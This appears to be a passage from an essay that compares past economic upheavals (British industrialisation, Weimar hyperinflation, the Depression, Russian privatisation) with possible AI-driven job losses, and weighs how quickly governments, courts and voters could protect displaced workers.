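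In Allen's model, wages stalled and later recovered for the same reason. New machines made capital scarce and very profitable, raising its return from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners saved much of this income and built more mills. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, further investment raised wages. Meanwhile, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half.

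*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes that labour's share of income fell. In newer data, the share was 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, and the extra profits came at the expense of landowners. Living standards could still lag behind output, because the goods British workers made were getting cheaper much faster than the food they bought. Suppose a mill sells 100 yards of cloth for 100 shillings and pays 60 in wages. Better machines double its output, and competition halves the price of cloth. The mill still takes in 100 shillings and pays 60, so labour's share is unchanged. If the price of bread stays the same, the workers can buy no more of it, although they make twice as much cloth. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

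Crafts also points out that Britain's population was growing three times as fast as before 1770. In earlier centuries, population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. The two historians still agree that living standards improved very slowly for decades.

Averages don't show how much people lost when their trades disappeared. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half between 1805 and the early 1830s. From 1811 to 1816 the Luddites, who were mostly textile workers, broke machines across the Midlands and the north of England. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops to stop it, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. In 1830 farm workers destroyed threshing machines across southern England, and the courts transported hundreds of them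 to Australia.

Reform came later and gradually. Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, appointed the first factory inspectors in 1833 and gave many working men in the towns the vote in 1867. A weaver who was 20 when the Luddite attacks began would have been 42 when the inspectors started work and 76 when the vote was extended. Courts, banks and Parliament kept working throughout, but for most of this period they answered to people who owned property.

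The comparison with AI is weakest on the recovery in wages, which caught up because the new mills and railways needed workers. If AI could also do the new jobs that investment creates, more investment might never raise demand for human workers. Crafts also objects to the comparison because productivity grew slowly in the industrial revolution, whereas people fear that AI will raise it quickly at workers' expense. In workers' favour, most adults in rich countries can now vote, but fewer than one in twenty people could in 1812.

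*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Allen thinks a new Engels' pause began in the US and Britain in the early 1970s. If Allen is right, wages that lag behind output in 2026 may be continuing an old trend, so they are weak evidence of AI's effects.

### Germany's great inflation

Germany paid for the First World War largely by borrowing, and afterwards covered its deficits by printing money. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations. The government printed still more money to support workers there who refused to cooperate. A dollar cost about 9,000 marks at the start of the year, 4 million in August and 17 billion by the end of October, according to the magazine Financial History.

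Someone in Germany who borrowed 90 million marks in January 1923 owed the equivalent of $10,000. By the end of October, a debt or savings account of that size was worth about half a cent.

Public institutions made this transfer larger. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, lent to some businesses at interest rates far below inflation, while businesses without access to these loans paid much more. Until late 1923, the courts generally let debtors repay old loans in worthless marks. The republic came close to failing that autumn, when Communists staged an uprising in Hamburg and Adolf Hitler attempted a coup in Munich. It survived, and in November it introduced a new currency and stopped printing money to pay its bills. A law of 1925 restored mortgages to a quarter of their original value, and government bonds to much less.

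Companies with large debts did well in the German hyperinflation. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2025), which uses newly digitised company records, finds that firms that owed more at the start of the inflation paid less interest, gained in share value relative to others and employed more people. Bankruptcies fell sharply. Exporters also gained because wages rose more slowly than prices, and many kept their earnings abroad in foreign currency (Financial History, 2022). Savers and pensioners lost most. In 1923, impoverished middle-class pensioners sold family heirlooms at an exhibition in a Berlin sports hall (German History in Documents and Images, *The Economy, 1918-1929*).

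The most famous winner was Hugo Stinnes, whom Germans called the "inflation king", according to Weimarer Republik's *Hugo Stinnes*. He came from a family of Ruhr entrepreneurs and was a major industrialist before the war. During the inflation he bought mines, shipping lines, newspapers and hotels, and The Spectator (1925) called him by far the greatest magnate on the Continent. He was bold, but he also had collateral and connections that a shopkeeper with the same idea lacked.

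The strategy depended on inflation continuing. When prices double every month, a borrower who waits three months to repay returns only an eighth of the loan's original value. Once prices were stable, inflation no longer eroded debts, and interest rates were high. Germany also had too many factories. *Path Dependence* describes how people had moved their money out of cash and into buildings and machinery, which left the country with excess output when inflation ended.

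Stinnes died in April 1924, five months after the new currency appeared. By June 1925 his business could not repay its short-term loans, and the big banks and the Reichsbank put up 40 million marks to prevent a complete collapse, according to the Auckland Star's *Financial Crisis* (1925). The Taranaki Daily News' *Millions in Debt* (1925) reported that month that coal was piling up at the Ruhr's pits. By October four banks were winding up most of the business, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. A business built on short-term debt would have been in trouble under anyone, though Stinnes might have sold assets sooner than the heirs who had taken over.

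AI would probably not cause an inflation like this one. If it makes goods cheaper and reduces some people's wages, heavily indebted households will find it harder to repay their existing debts, the opposite of what happened to German borrowers in 1923. The closest parallel would be a government that had lost its tax revenue and printed money to replace people's wages.

### The Great Depression in two countries

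The Depression made debts heavier. American industrial output fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1932, and German output by about 40%. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Germany had about six million unemployed in early 1932, roughly 30% of its workers.

During the Great Depression, American consumer prices fell by about a quarter, so a teacher who kept the same salary could buy about a third more. Farmers were among the biggest losers, and many lost their land. A farmer who owed $2,000 needed about 1,900 bushels of wheat to repay it at 1929 prices and about 5,300 at 1932 prices.

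In the United States, about 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the federal government at first did little for the unemployed. Voters replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932. Within months the new government had closed all banks for inspection, reopened the sound ones and insured deposits. It later created public jobs for millions, old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and a legal right to join a union. The Supreme Court struck down parts of the programme, Congress refused to let Roosevelt add judges who might have been friendlier, and elections took place on schedule.

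Germany already had unemployment insurance, and its last government with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 over who should pay for it. After that, chancellors governed mainly through the president's emergency powers. In 1932 the president issued more than ten times as many emergency decrees as parliament passed laws. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut spending, wages and benefits. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within six months the Nazis had banned independent trade unions and every other party.

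Historians have several compatible explanations for the difference, and one is the age of the democracy. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared elections in 28 countries between the wars and found that long slumps helped far-right parties most in countries that had little experience of democracy, had lost the First World War, or already had such parties in parliament. All three conditions applied to Germany, whose democracy was eleven years old in 1930, while Americans had been electing presidents for 140 years.

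Policy also mattered. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazi vote rose more in the German districts where Brüning's spending cuts and tax rises hit harder. The historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning had little choice, since hardly anyone would lend to Germany and voters who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 feared another. If Borchardt was right, the hyperinflation had left the state with fewer ways to deal with the Depression.

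A third explanation is that a few conservative politicians made a disastrous decision. The Nazis had lost two million votes in the November 1932 election, and Hitler took office only because President Hindenburg's advisers persuaded him that they could control Hitler. Weak institutions may have created the need for such a bargain, but they did not make it inevitable.

Gary King and colleagues found that the Nazis gained most among shopkeepers, craftsmen and other self-employed people who had become poorer but were unlikely to become unemployed, while the unemployed turned mostly to the Communists. Political trouble from AI might likewise come from people whose incomes are falling, well before most of them lose their work.

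Germany's economy recovered under dictatorship. Unemployment fell to about one million by 1937, partly through rearmament, while American unemployment was still high. Germany looks more successful if judged by employment alone, but its workers no longer had independent unions to bargain over wages, and Jewish Germans lost their businesses and many of their rights.

The Depression idled factories and workers whose skills employers still wanted, so higher spending could put both back to work. It might do less for a translator whose work AI does more cheaply. Governments also respond to slumps much faster now than in 1930, as they did in 2008 and 2020.

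### Russia after the Soviet Union

Russia's economy shrank by 45% between 1989 and 1998, according to Inter Press Service (2017). The real fall may have been smaller, and Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, consider its size very uncertain because Soviet and later figures are hard to compare. Property changed hands even faster. The state's net wealth was about three times national income in 1990, and most of it was gone by 1995, the three economists explain on VoxEU. Very high inflation wiped out household savings at the same time.

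Male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). The death rate among men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74%, while infant mortality fell. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* cites an estimate of four million extra deaths in Russia between 1990 and 1995.

Hospitals were short of money, but Brainerd and Cutler found little sign that worse treatment caused most of these deaths. In the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, for example, more people had strokes, but the share who died from them did not rise. The two most important causes they could identify were alcohol and the stress of a poor outlook for the future, but much of the rise in deaths remains unexplained. Some of it may have been a delayed effect of an anti-alcohol campaign in the 1980s, which had postponed deaths among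 heavy drinkers.

Poland and Czechoslovakia also had severe economic shocks after communism, yet death rates there hardly rose. Inequality also grew less in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic than in Russia. In Russia, the poorest half of the population received about 30% of all income in 1990–1991 and less than 10% in the mid-1990s. That drop alone would have cut their income by two-thirds, and total income was falling as well. The share of the richest 1% rose from less than 5% to more than 20% by 2015.

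### Boldness or connections?

The loans-for-shares deals of 1995–1996 are the best-known example of how some Russians became rich in those years. The government borrowed about $800 million from businessmen and gave them shares in 12 large companies as security. When it didn't repay, the lenders auctioned the shares, usually to themselves. This table uses figures from *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010).

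| Stake | Who took it | State received | Market value, October 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos, 45% | Outside businessman | $160 million | $291 million |
| Sibneft, 51% | Outside businessman | $107 million | $128 million |
| Norilsk Nickel, 38% | Outside businessman | $230 million | $264 million |
| LUKoil, 5% | Its own managers | $41 million | $383 million |
| Surgutneftegaz, 40% | Its own managers | $88 million | $288 million |

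The three outsiders, who became known as oligarchs, paid a total of about $185 million less than the market price. The two groups of Soviet-era managers paid $542 million less. The discount on Surgutneftegaz is doubtful, because the buyer also had to pay $227 million of the company's unpaid taxes. But LUKoil's managers alone received a discount of $342 million, nearly twice the three oligarchs' combined discount.

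Treisman makes a good case that the outsiders took real risks. The Communists were expected to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals, and most foreign investors refused to take part. The investor George Soros reportedly called the Sibneft shares worthless. The companies had huge debts, criminal gangs had a hold on some of them, and most of the oligarchs survived assassination attempts. An investor willing to take similar risks on the open market could have put $150 million into a broad range of Russian shares in September 1998 and had $8.4 billion by May 2008.

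But a willingness to take risks wasn't enough to get into the auctions, because the organisers disqualified rivals on technicalities, including some who had offered tens of millions of dollars more than the winner. When Surgutneftegaz auctioned its own shares in Siberia, the local airport closed for the day. The winners also had the money and media to help President Boris Yeltsin win the election, and so could reduce the risk that frightened others away.

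In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky (2009) followed 296 leading business figures of the 1990s. Of these, 132 were insiders, who owed their start to a position in the Soviet elite or to close ties with someone who had one. The other 164, the outsiders, were about ten years younger on average, and many had founded banks or consumer businesses that the Soviet economy lacked. Enterprise clearly mattered at this stage, but political ties mattered more later. In 1996, experts rated active supporters of Yeltsin's campaign about 23% more influential than other tycoons, whereas outsiders were never rated more than about 13% above insiders. Some of the 23% may reflect Yeltsin's choice of allies, since any candidate would seek help from people who were already powerful.

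The study probably overstates the rewards of boldness. Its earliest source is a ranking from 1995, after several years of violent struggle over property, so it mostly leaves out people who took similar risks but had already gone bankrupt or been killed.

Many of the winners didn't keep what they had gained. By 2006, 158 of the 296 had lost control of their businesses, 130 of them through state action, hostile takeovers or their own partners. Most of those who lost businesses in these ways under Yeltsin were Soviet-era insiders, and their companies often went to newer tycoons with better connections. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and rebuilt the central government's power. The yearly risk of losing a business stayed about the same under him, but the chance that an owner who lost one would then face arrest, exile or an attempt on their life rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Mikhail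 Khodorkovsky, who had turned Yukos into one of Russia's best-run companies, went to prison, and the state broke up the firm.

The Russian state was still taking property thirty years after privatisation. Between February 2022 and June 2025 it seized assets worth about $50 billion, according to an estimate in OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*. bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* reports that the state's actions affected 25 of the 204 Russians on recent billionaire lists.

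Russia is a poor guide to how AI fortunes will begin, because the Russian state handed over oil fields and smelters that already existed, whereas private investors are building AI companies largely with their own and borrowed money. The parallel would be closer if a government took over failing AI companies in a crisis and later sold them cheaply to people it trusted.

### What the cases jointly support

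Faster shocks did not always do more damage to institutions. The Depression reached the United States and Germany at about the same speed, but only Germany became a dictatorship. Industrialization in Britain took generations, yet most people whose trades disappeared got no help in time.

Speed had a clearer effect on who ended up owning what. In Germany and Russia, property changed hands before courts and parliaments had worked out fair rules, and later remedies undid little of it. The German law of 1925 gave mortgage lenders back a quarter of their money. In Russia, the poorest half's share of income had recovered only to about 18% by 2015. When the Russian state took companies back from tycoons, it did not return them to the public. If AI moved wealth very quickly, rules made five years later might come too late to help most of the people who lost out.

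Institutions that were strong beforehand seem to have helped, but it is easy to judge institutions strong only because they survived. The age of a democracy is a fairer test because it can be measured before a crisis. By that measure, the United States was better placed than Germany in 1929. Age doesn't explain why Poland did better than Russia, since both had only just left communism. Poland's hope of joining the European Union may have mattered more, because it gave Polish politicians a reason to keep to European rules.

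Gains lasted longest when they didn't depend on a temporary policy or one ruler's favour. British mill owners kept their profits because property law hardly changed. A German farmer who had paid off a mortgage in worthless marks still owned the farm in 1926, even after a new law made him repay part of the loan. By contrast, Stinnes's companies needed inflation to continue, and Russia's tycoons needed the president's goodwill. Khodorkovsky was well connected in 1996, but the president he had connections to was out of office by 2003.

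## Can existing institutions protect people through a fast transition?

In several earlier upheavals, courts and parliaments survived but failed to protect most people in time. Today's institutions could do better with AI because it may spread slowly enough for people to adjust, governments have acted quickly in recent emergencies, AI's owners need the law too, and voters greatly outnumber those owners.

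### Would slow adoption leave time to adapt?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for expecting a slow transition. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't imply a minor effect.

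Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of better AI models, the products that companies build with them, the decision to use those products, and their spread through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a hospital may take years to make full use of software it already owns.

The pace matters because people leave jobs anyway. Suppose a trade employs 100,000 people and 2,500 of them retire each year. If AI removes 40% of the jobs over twenty years, or 2,000 a year, employers needn't lay anyone off and can still hire 500 beginners a year. If AI removes the same number over five years, or 8,000 a year, 5,500 people a year have to leave before retirement.

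Software is the best test so far, because AI is very capable there and few regulations slow its use. AI has sped up coding far more than software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect this to continue, because even with better models, people will still need to decide what to build and answer for what the team delivers. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists in which employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three and a half years, that difference would make the profession about 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been, which is a substantial effect even without mass layoffs.

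Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also weakens their case. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But the cuts put people out of work even if the forecasts behind them are wrong, and the time it takes to install AI doesn't delay such cuts.

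Narayanan (2026) adds in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that reliability has improved much less than ability. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time could always do the same 70% of tasks correctly, or it might fail at any task. An employer could hand those tasks over to the first kind of agent, but would have to check everything the second kind did.

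Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries. That view is harder to defend now, because four months later AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof was one of several advances in mathematics and physics within ten days, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so these results don't show that AI can make such discoveries alone.

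The new results do less to weaken the claim that adoption will be slow. A computer can check a proof, but a new medicine may need ten to fifteen years of trials with thousands of people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers had warmed to their thesis after the disappointing release of GPT-5. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute the thesis. But the new results suggest that adoption could be fast wherever software can check the work.

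In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it could, people would no longer be needed to decide what to build or to check the result. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. These are fair objections to any promise about the long run, but they don't show that the next ten years will be fast. Narayanan also says the claim holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

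A bigger problem is that extra time helps only if someone uses it. Britain's handloom weaving trade declined over decades, and the weavers got almost no help. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, of "sclerosis in the federal government", which makes emergency restrictions on AI companies look easier than ordinary preparation. They were writing about criminal and military misuse of AI, but the same government would have to modernise unemployment insurance.

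### How fast governments moved in 2008 and 2020

Governments that are slow to prepare can still be quick in a crisis.

| Response | Sum | First money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | $700 billion authorised, of which about $245 billion went to banks | Six weeks after Lehman Brothers failed | The largest banks stayed open, and banks repaid more than they had received |
| US relief law of March 2020 | About $2.2 trillion | About two weeks after the law passed | Household income after tax and inflation rose by about 6% that year |
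| British furlough scheme, 2020–2021 | About £70 billion | About five weeks after the announcement | The state paid most of the wages for 11.7 million jobs at some point |

The American bank rescue nearly failed. Lehman, a large investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down the rescue fund, and share prices plunged the same afternoon. Congress passed a revised version four days later. Homeowners waited longer for help than the banks did, and got less. In 2009 the government set out to help three to four million homeowners with their mortgages, but by the end of 2010 only about half a million had a lasting cut in their payments.

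Households did far better in 2020. Unemployment reached almost 15% that April, but most adults received $1,200 and unemployed people got an extra $600 a week on top of their usual benefits. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The Census Bureau's broader poverty rate, which counts government aid as income, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.2% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021.

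The government paid out the money faster than it could check who should get it. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Some people still waited months for benefits, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in the unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion.

### Could a rescue become permanent?

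The 2020 relief law cost about 10% of a year's GDP, which the government borrowed. If AI displaced five million Americans, paying each of them $40,000 a year would cost $200 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP. Paying thirty million people the same amount would cost $1.2 trillion a year, about 4% of GDP, and within three years the total would exceed the cost of the 2020 law. The government could borrow the smaller sum for a long time but would need new taxes to cover the larger one.

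The pandemic programmes were also designed on the assumption that most of the jobs would come back, and most did. US unemployment was below 4% by the end of 2021. A furlough payment made sense for a waiter whose restaurant was going to reopen, because it kept a good match between worker and employer. For a translator whose agency now uses software instead, it would only postpone the search for other work.

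Political support faded as the emergency eased. Congress let a larger tax credit for families expire at the end of 2021, along with most of the other aid. It did so even though nothing had gone wrong with the payments and most of the parents who lost them could still vote. Child poverty, on the same broad measure, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022.

However, the US has run a permanent income programme, Social Security, for more than eighty years. This public pension system costs about 5% of GDP a year and pays around seventy million people. It has lasted partly because voters believe they paid for their pensions through a tax on wages. Support for people displaced by AI would need a different source of money and probably a different justification. The 2020 response is therefore good evidence that rich countries can send out money within weeks, but weak evidence that they would keep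 doing so for decades.

### Why AI's owners need the law

AI companies have unusually strong reasons to want working courts. A data centre depends on a lease, a loan, an electricity contract and an order for chips, and much of its value comes from customers' promises to pay over many years. If nobody could enforce those promises, the owners would lose much of that value. Power lines and cables are also hard to guard in a country without public order. Some of the richest and best-connected people would therefore be among those with the most to lose if the state failed.

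This is a good argument that commercial law would survive, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. In England, for example, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts from the 1600s to the early 1900s, turning common land and open fields covering about a fifth of the country into private plots. Anyone who could prove a legal right to use the land received a share. Many poor families had grazed a cow or gathered firewood there only by custom, and they often got nothing, even though the law worked as Parliament intended.

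Modern benefits also have weaker legal protection than property. The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes someone's land. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to their Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. If AI made wages scarce, shareholders and benefit claimants could both rely on the courts, but the legislature could cut the claimants' income far more easily.

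Owners might also prefer private protection. The economist Konstantin Sonin argued in 2003 that Russia's tycoons had reason to keep public courts weak, because they could pay for their own security and use their influence to take assets from people who couldn't afford protection. AI companies could likewise rely on private arbitration, as large companies do in Hammond's timeline.

Owners who want public order can pay for policing or welfare. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, combined repression with welfare. He banned socialist organisations in 1878, then introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, partly to win workers away from socialism. But Germany's factories and army needed those workers. If owners wanted only order, not labour, policing would look much cheaper than welfare. State and local governments in the US spent about $135 billion on police in 2021,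 a small fraction of the $5 trillion or more that a basic income of $15,000 would cost each year.

### Can voters outweigh the owners?

Voters could still insist on the payments. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken governments' reasons to look after people, but they accept that a stable and effective democracy can override the interests of capital. They doubt this would last without other changes, because people might lose their economic value before the reforms were complete.

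Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary voters influence policy even now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy and found that average citizens' views had almost no separate effect once they allowed for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Other researchers reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. But this research counts roughly the top tenth of earners as rich, and the owners of AI companies can spend far more on politics than a typical person in that group. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million.

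People have also won protection from automation by refusing to work. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes two cases. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months. American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted. Both groups succeeded while employers still needed them, which supports writing protections into contracts and law early.

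Dorrell also points out that a government funded mainly by taxes on large technology companies might start to answer to those companies. Voters could still remove it, but its successor would depend on the same companies for revenue.

AI might help governments serve voters better. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests using it to gather citizens' views in much more detail than an opinion poll can, to trace which companies lobbied for a bill, and to audit public bodies. Software has already made some aid more accurate. In 2020 the government of Togo had no complete register of its poor, so researchers helped it use satellite images and mobile-phone records to choose whom to pay. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this missed fewer poor people than paying everyone in selected areas would have, though a full register would have been better.

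Automation can also do harm quickly in a badly run office. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's findings and found that 93% were wrong. By then it had taken many people's wages and tax refunds. Today's AI is far more capable, but the state's main mistake was to act on the results without giving people a proper chance to dispute them.

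Barhoumi and colleagues call state capacity a "binding constraint" on a fair transition, because governments would have to change how they collect tax, pay benefits and supervise banks all at once. They warn that few people may use a new benefit if the forms are complicated or claiming carries a stigma. If ten million people lost their work, 70% qualified for help, 60% of those applied, and the office paid 80% of applicants within a month, only about 3.4 million people would get money within that month, even if the legislature had approved the benefit and the treasury had the funds.

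### What governments had done by December 2026

Most of the measures already in force offer information, training or a few months of income.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI checkbox | In force since March 2025 | Asks employers filing notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause |
| Singapore's jobseeker support | In force since April 2025 | Pays some people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months |
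| US grants for short training courses | In force since July 2026 | Extends aid for low-income students to job training as short as eight weeks |
| European Globalisation Adjustment Fund | Covers automation since 2021 | Helps retrain workers, usually after at least 200 redundancies |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, US | Proposed in November 2025 | Would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI |
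| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, US | Proposed in October 2026 | Would raise and extend unemployment benefits |

The October bill is the more ambitious of the two American proposals. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced it as a safeguard against AI job losses. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks under the current standard. The bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also stop states from capping benefits below 26 weeks, as some now do, and would pay "transition wages" to people who retrain. States would have until January 2028 to raise their caps, so even if the bill passed immediately, it might not help someone who lost a job in 2027.

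The 8.5% threshold could also miss the kind of harm AI seems most likely to cause. With today's labour force, an 8.5% unemployment rate would mean more than 14 million unemployed people, about twice the current number. The rate may never get that high, because people shut out of office work often aren't counted as unemployed.

Help that depends on proving AI was the cause would miss even more people. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had ticked New York's box for reporting AI-related layoffs, and its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Whether employers are hiding their use of AI or AI caused very few of those layoffs, almost nobody would have qualified. A US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade required them to show that trade was to blame. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI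 policy playbook* recommends stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason, which would avoid this problem.

The trade programme offered some older workers wage insurance, an idea worth copying. It covered part of the gap in pay when someone took a lower-paid job. If a clerk who had earned $45,000 found work at $35,000, the programme could pay half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people eligible for the insurance returned to work sooner and earned more over time, and that it paid for itself. Wage insurance would not help people who couldn't find another job.

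### When each protection would work

Slow adoption protects experienced workers as long as their trade shrinks no faster than they retire, but beginners whom employers no longer hire will still need help. Legislatures will pass an emergency response only if the damage is sudden and visible enough, and the response can be temporary only if the lost jobs come back or people find new ones. The owners' need for law protects people in proportion to what they own, so it would protect more people if more of them held shares in AI companies. Voters can protect themselves as long as elections still decide who governs and public offices can deliver what the winners promise.

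Job losses may be hardest to handle when they are too fast for retirement to absorb but too slow to look like an emergency. If the trade of 100,000 people lost 40% of its jobs over ten years, it would lose 4,000 a year, 1,500 more than the number of workers retiring. If a quarter of the American labour force worked in trades like this, about 650,000 people a year would have to leave their trade before retirement, or 6.5 million over the decade, and employers would have no openings for beginners. But American employers already lay off about 1.6 million people every month, so an extra 650,000 a year would barely show in the monthly figures.

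## Would people and organisations that act fast and take risks gain most?

Government help for people who lose work to AI may come late or not at all, so some people plan to prepare early. Many people in the technology industry think AI will benefit those with the most "agency". An agentic actor is a person or organisation that acts on its own initiative without waiting for rules or instructions. The term does not refer to AI agents, which are software. Agency is different from risk tolerance, which is the willingness to accept a chance of a large loss for a chance of a large gain. For example, an accountant who automates the firm's bookkeeping before anyone asks shows initiative but risks little. It takes much less initiative for a clerk to put a lifetime's savings into one AI company through a phone app, but the risk is far larger.

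### Who makes the claim

Segato's *Agency Is Eating the World* makes the clearest case, arguing that determination now matters more than education or specialised skill. Segato works at Replit, whose AI tool lets people who can't program build their own software. Osmani's *High Agency Matters* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considers agency "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce" than intelligence. The VC Corner, a newsletter, says more bluntly in its own *Agency Is Eating the World* that "if you're waiting for permission, you're already too late."

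The hurry comes from talk of a "permanent underclass". *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) describes the idea that people have limited time to build wealth before AI and robots replace human labour, after which everyone stays in the class they have reached. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told Sun that this year could be a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". The New Yorker describes the phrase as partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear, and cites a meme account that gave people two years to start a podcast. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* links the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who doesn't seem to have used the phrase in public. According to Sun, most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass.

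Some admirers of agency don't expect it either. In *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, swyx thinks wealth gaps will widen but that AI also makes it easier for people who learn to use it to rise.

All of this is informal writing, and some of the writers have a stake in the idea. Replit, for example, sells its product to exactly the people Segato praises. Still, the argument has definite steps:

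1. Large projects used to need specialists, who spent years learning their trade, so employers relied on degrees and job titles.
2. AI now supplies much of that skill cheaply. Segato once needed nine months to get from an idea to a working prototype, and says a far better product now takes a week.
3. A few people can therefore do what used to take a large company. The image-generation company Midjourney has 40 employees and $500 million in yearly revenue, or $12.5 million each.
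4. Openings are brief, because rivals have the same tools and AI may eventually do the founder's work too.
5. People who wait for a qualification, a manager's approval or a clear rule will miss them.

Segato accepts that experts will still be needed in medicine, defence and other fields where mistakes can kill, and that someone who runs a company alone has no colleague to catch the AI's errors, for instance in a tax return. A bigger weakness in the argument is that a tool everyone can buy for $20 a month gives nobody a lasting advantage. If anyone can build a booking app for barbershops in a week, it will soon have many competitors.

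### A bet that enriches the average player and ruins most of them

In *31-year-old millionaire has zero sympathy for unemployed Gen Z's 'excuses'*, Royle (2026) profiles the founder Timothy Armoo, who says it is now "scarily easy" to build a business and get rich. We can't tell from such profiles whether boldness usually makes people richer, because of survivorship bias: business magazines rarely profile people who tried something similar and went broke.

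Suppose 1,024 people start with $1,000 each and bet everything they have ten times. Each time, they have an equal chance of doubling their money or losing 60% of it. The average result of the first bet is $1,200, halfway between $2,000 and $400, so ten bets multiply average wealth by 1.2 to the power 10, or about 6.2. But a win and a loss turn $1,000 into $800. The typical player has five of each and ends with about a third of the original $1,000.

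| Wins in ten bets | Number of players | Each ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $1,024,000 |
| 9 | 10 | $204,800 |
| 8 | 45 | $40,960 |
| 7 | 120 | $8,192 |
| 6 | 210 | $1,638 |
| 5 | 252 | $328 |
| 4 | 210 | $66 |
| 3 or fewer | 176 | $13 or less |

About 38% of the players end ahead, and someone who refused to play would be richer than the other 62%. The eleven luckiest players hold almost half of all the money. All eleven were extremely bold, but so was everyone who finished with $13, so interviewing only the eleven would not show how boldness usually turns out.

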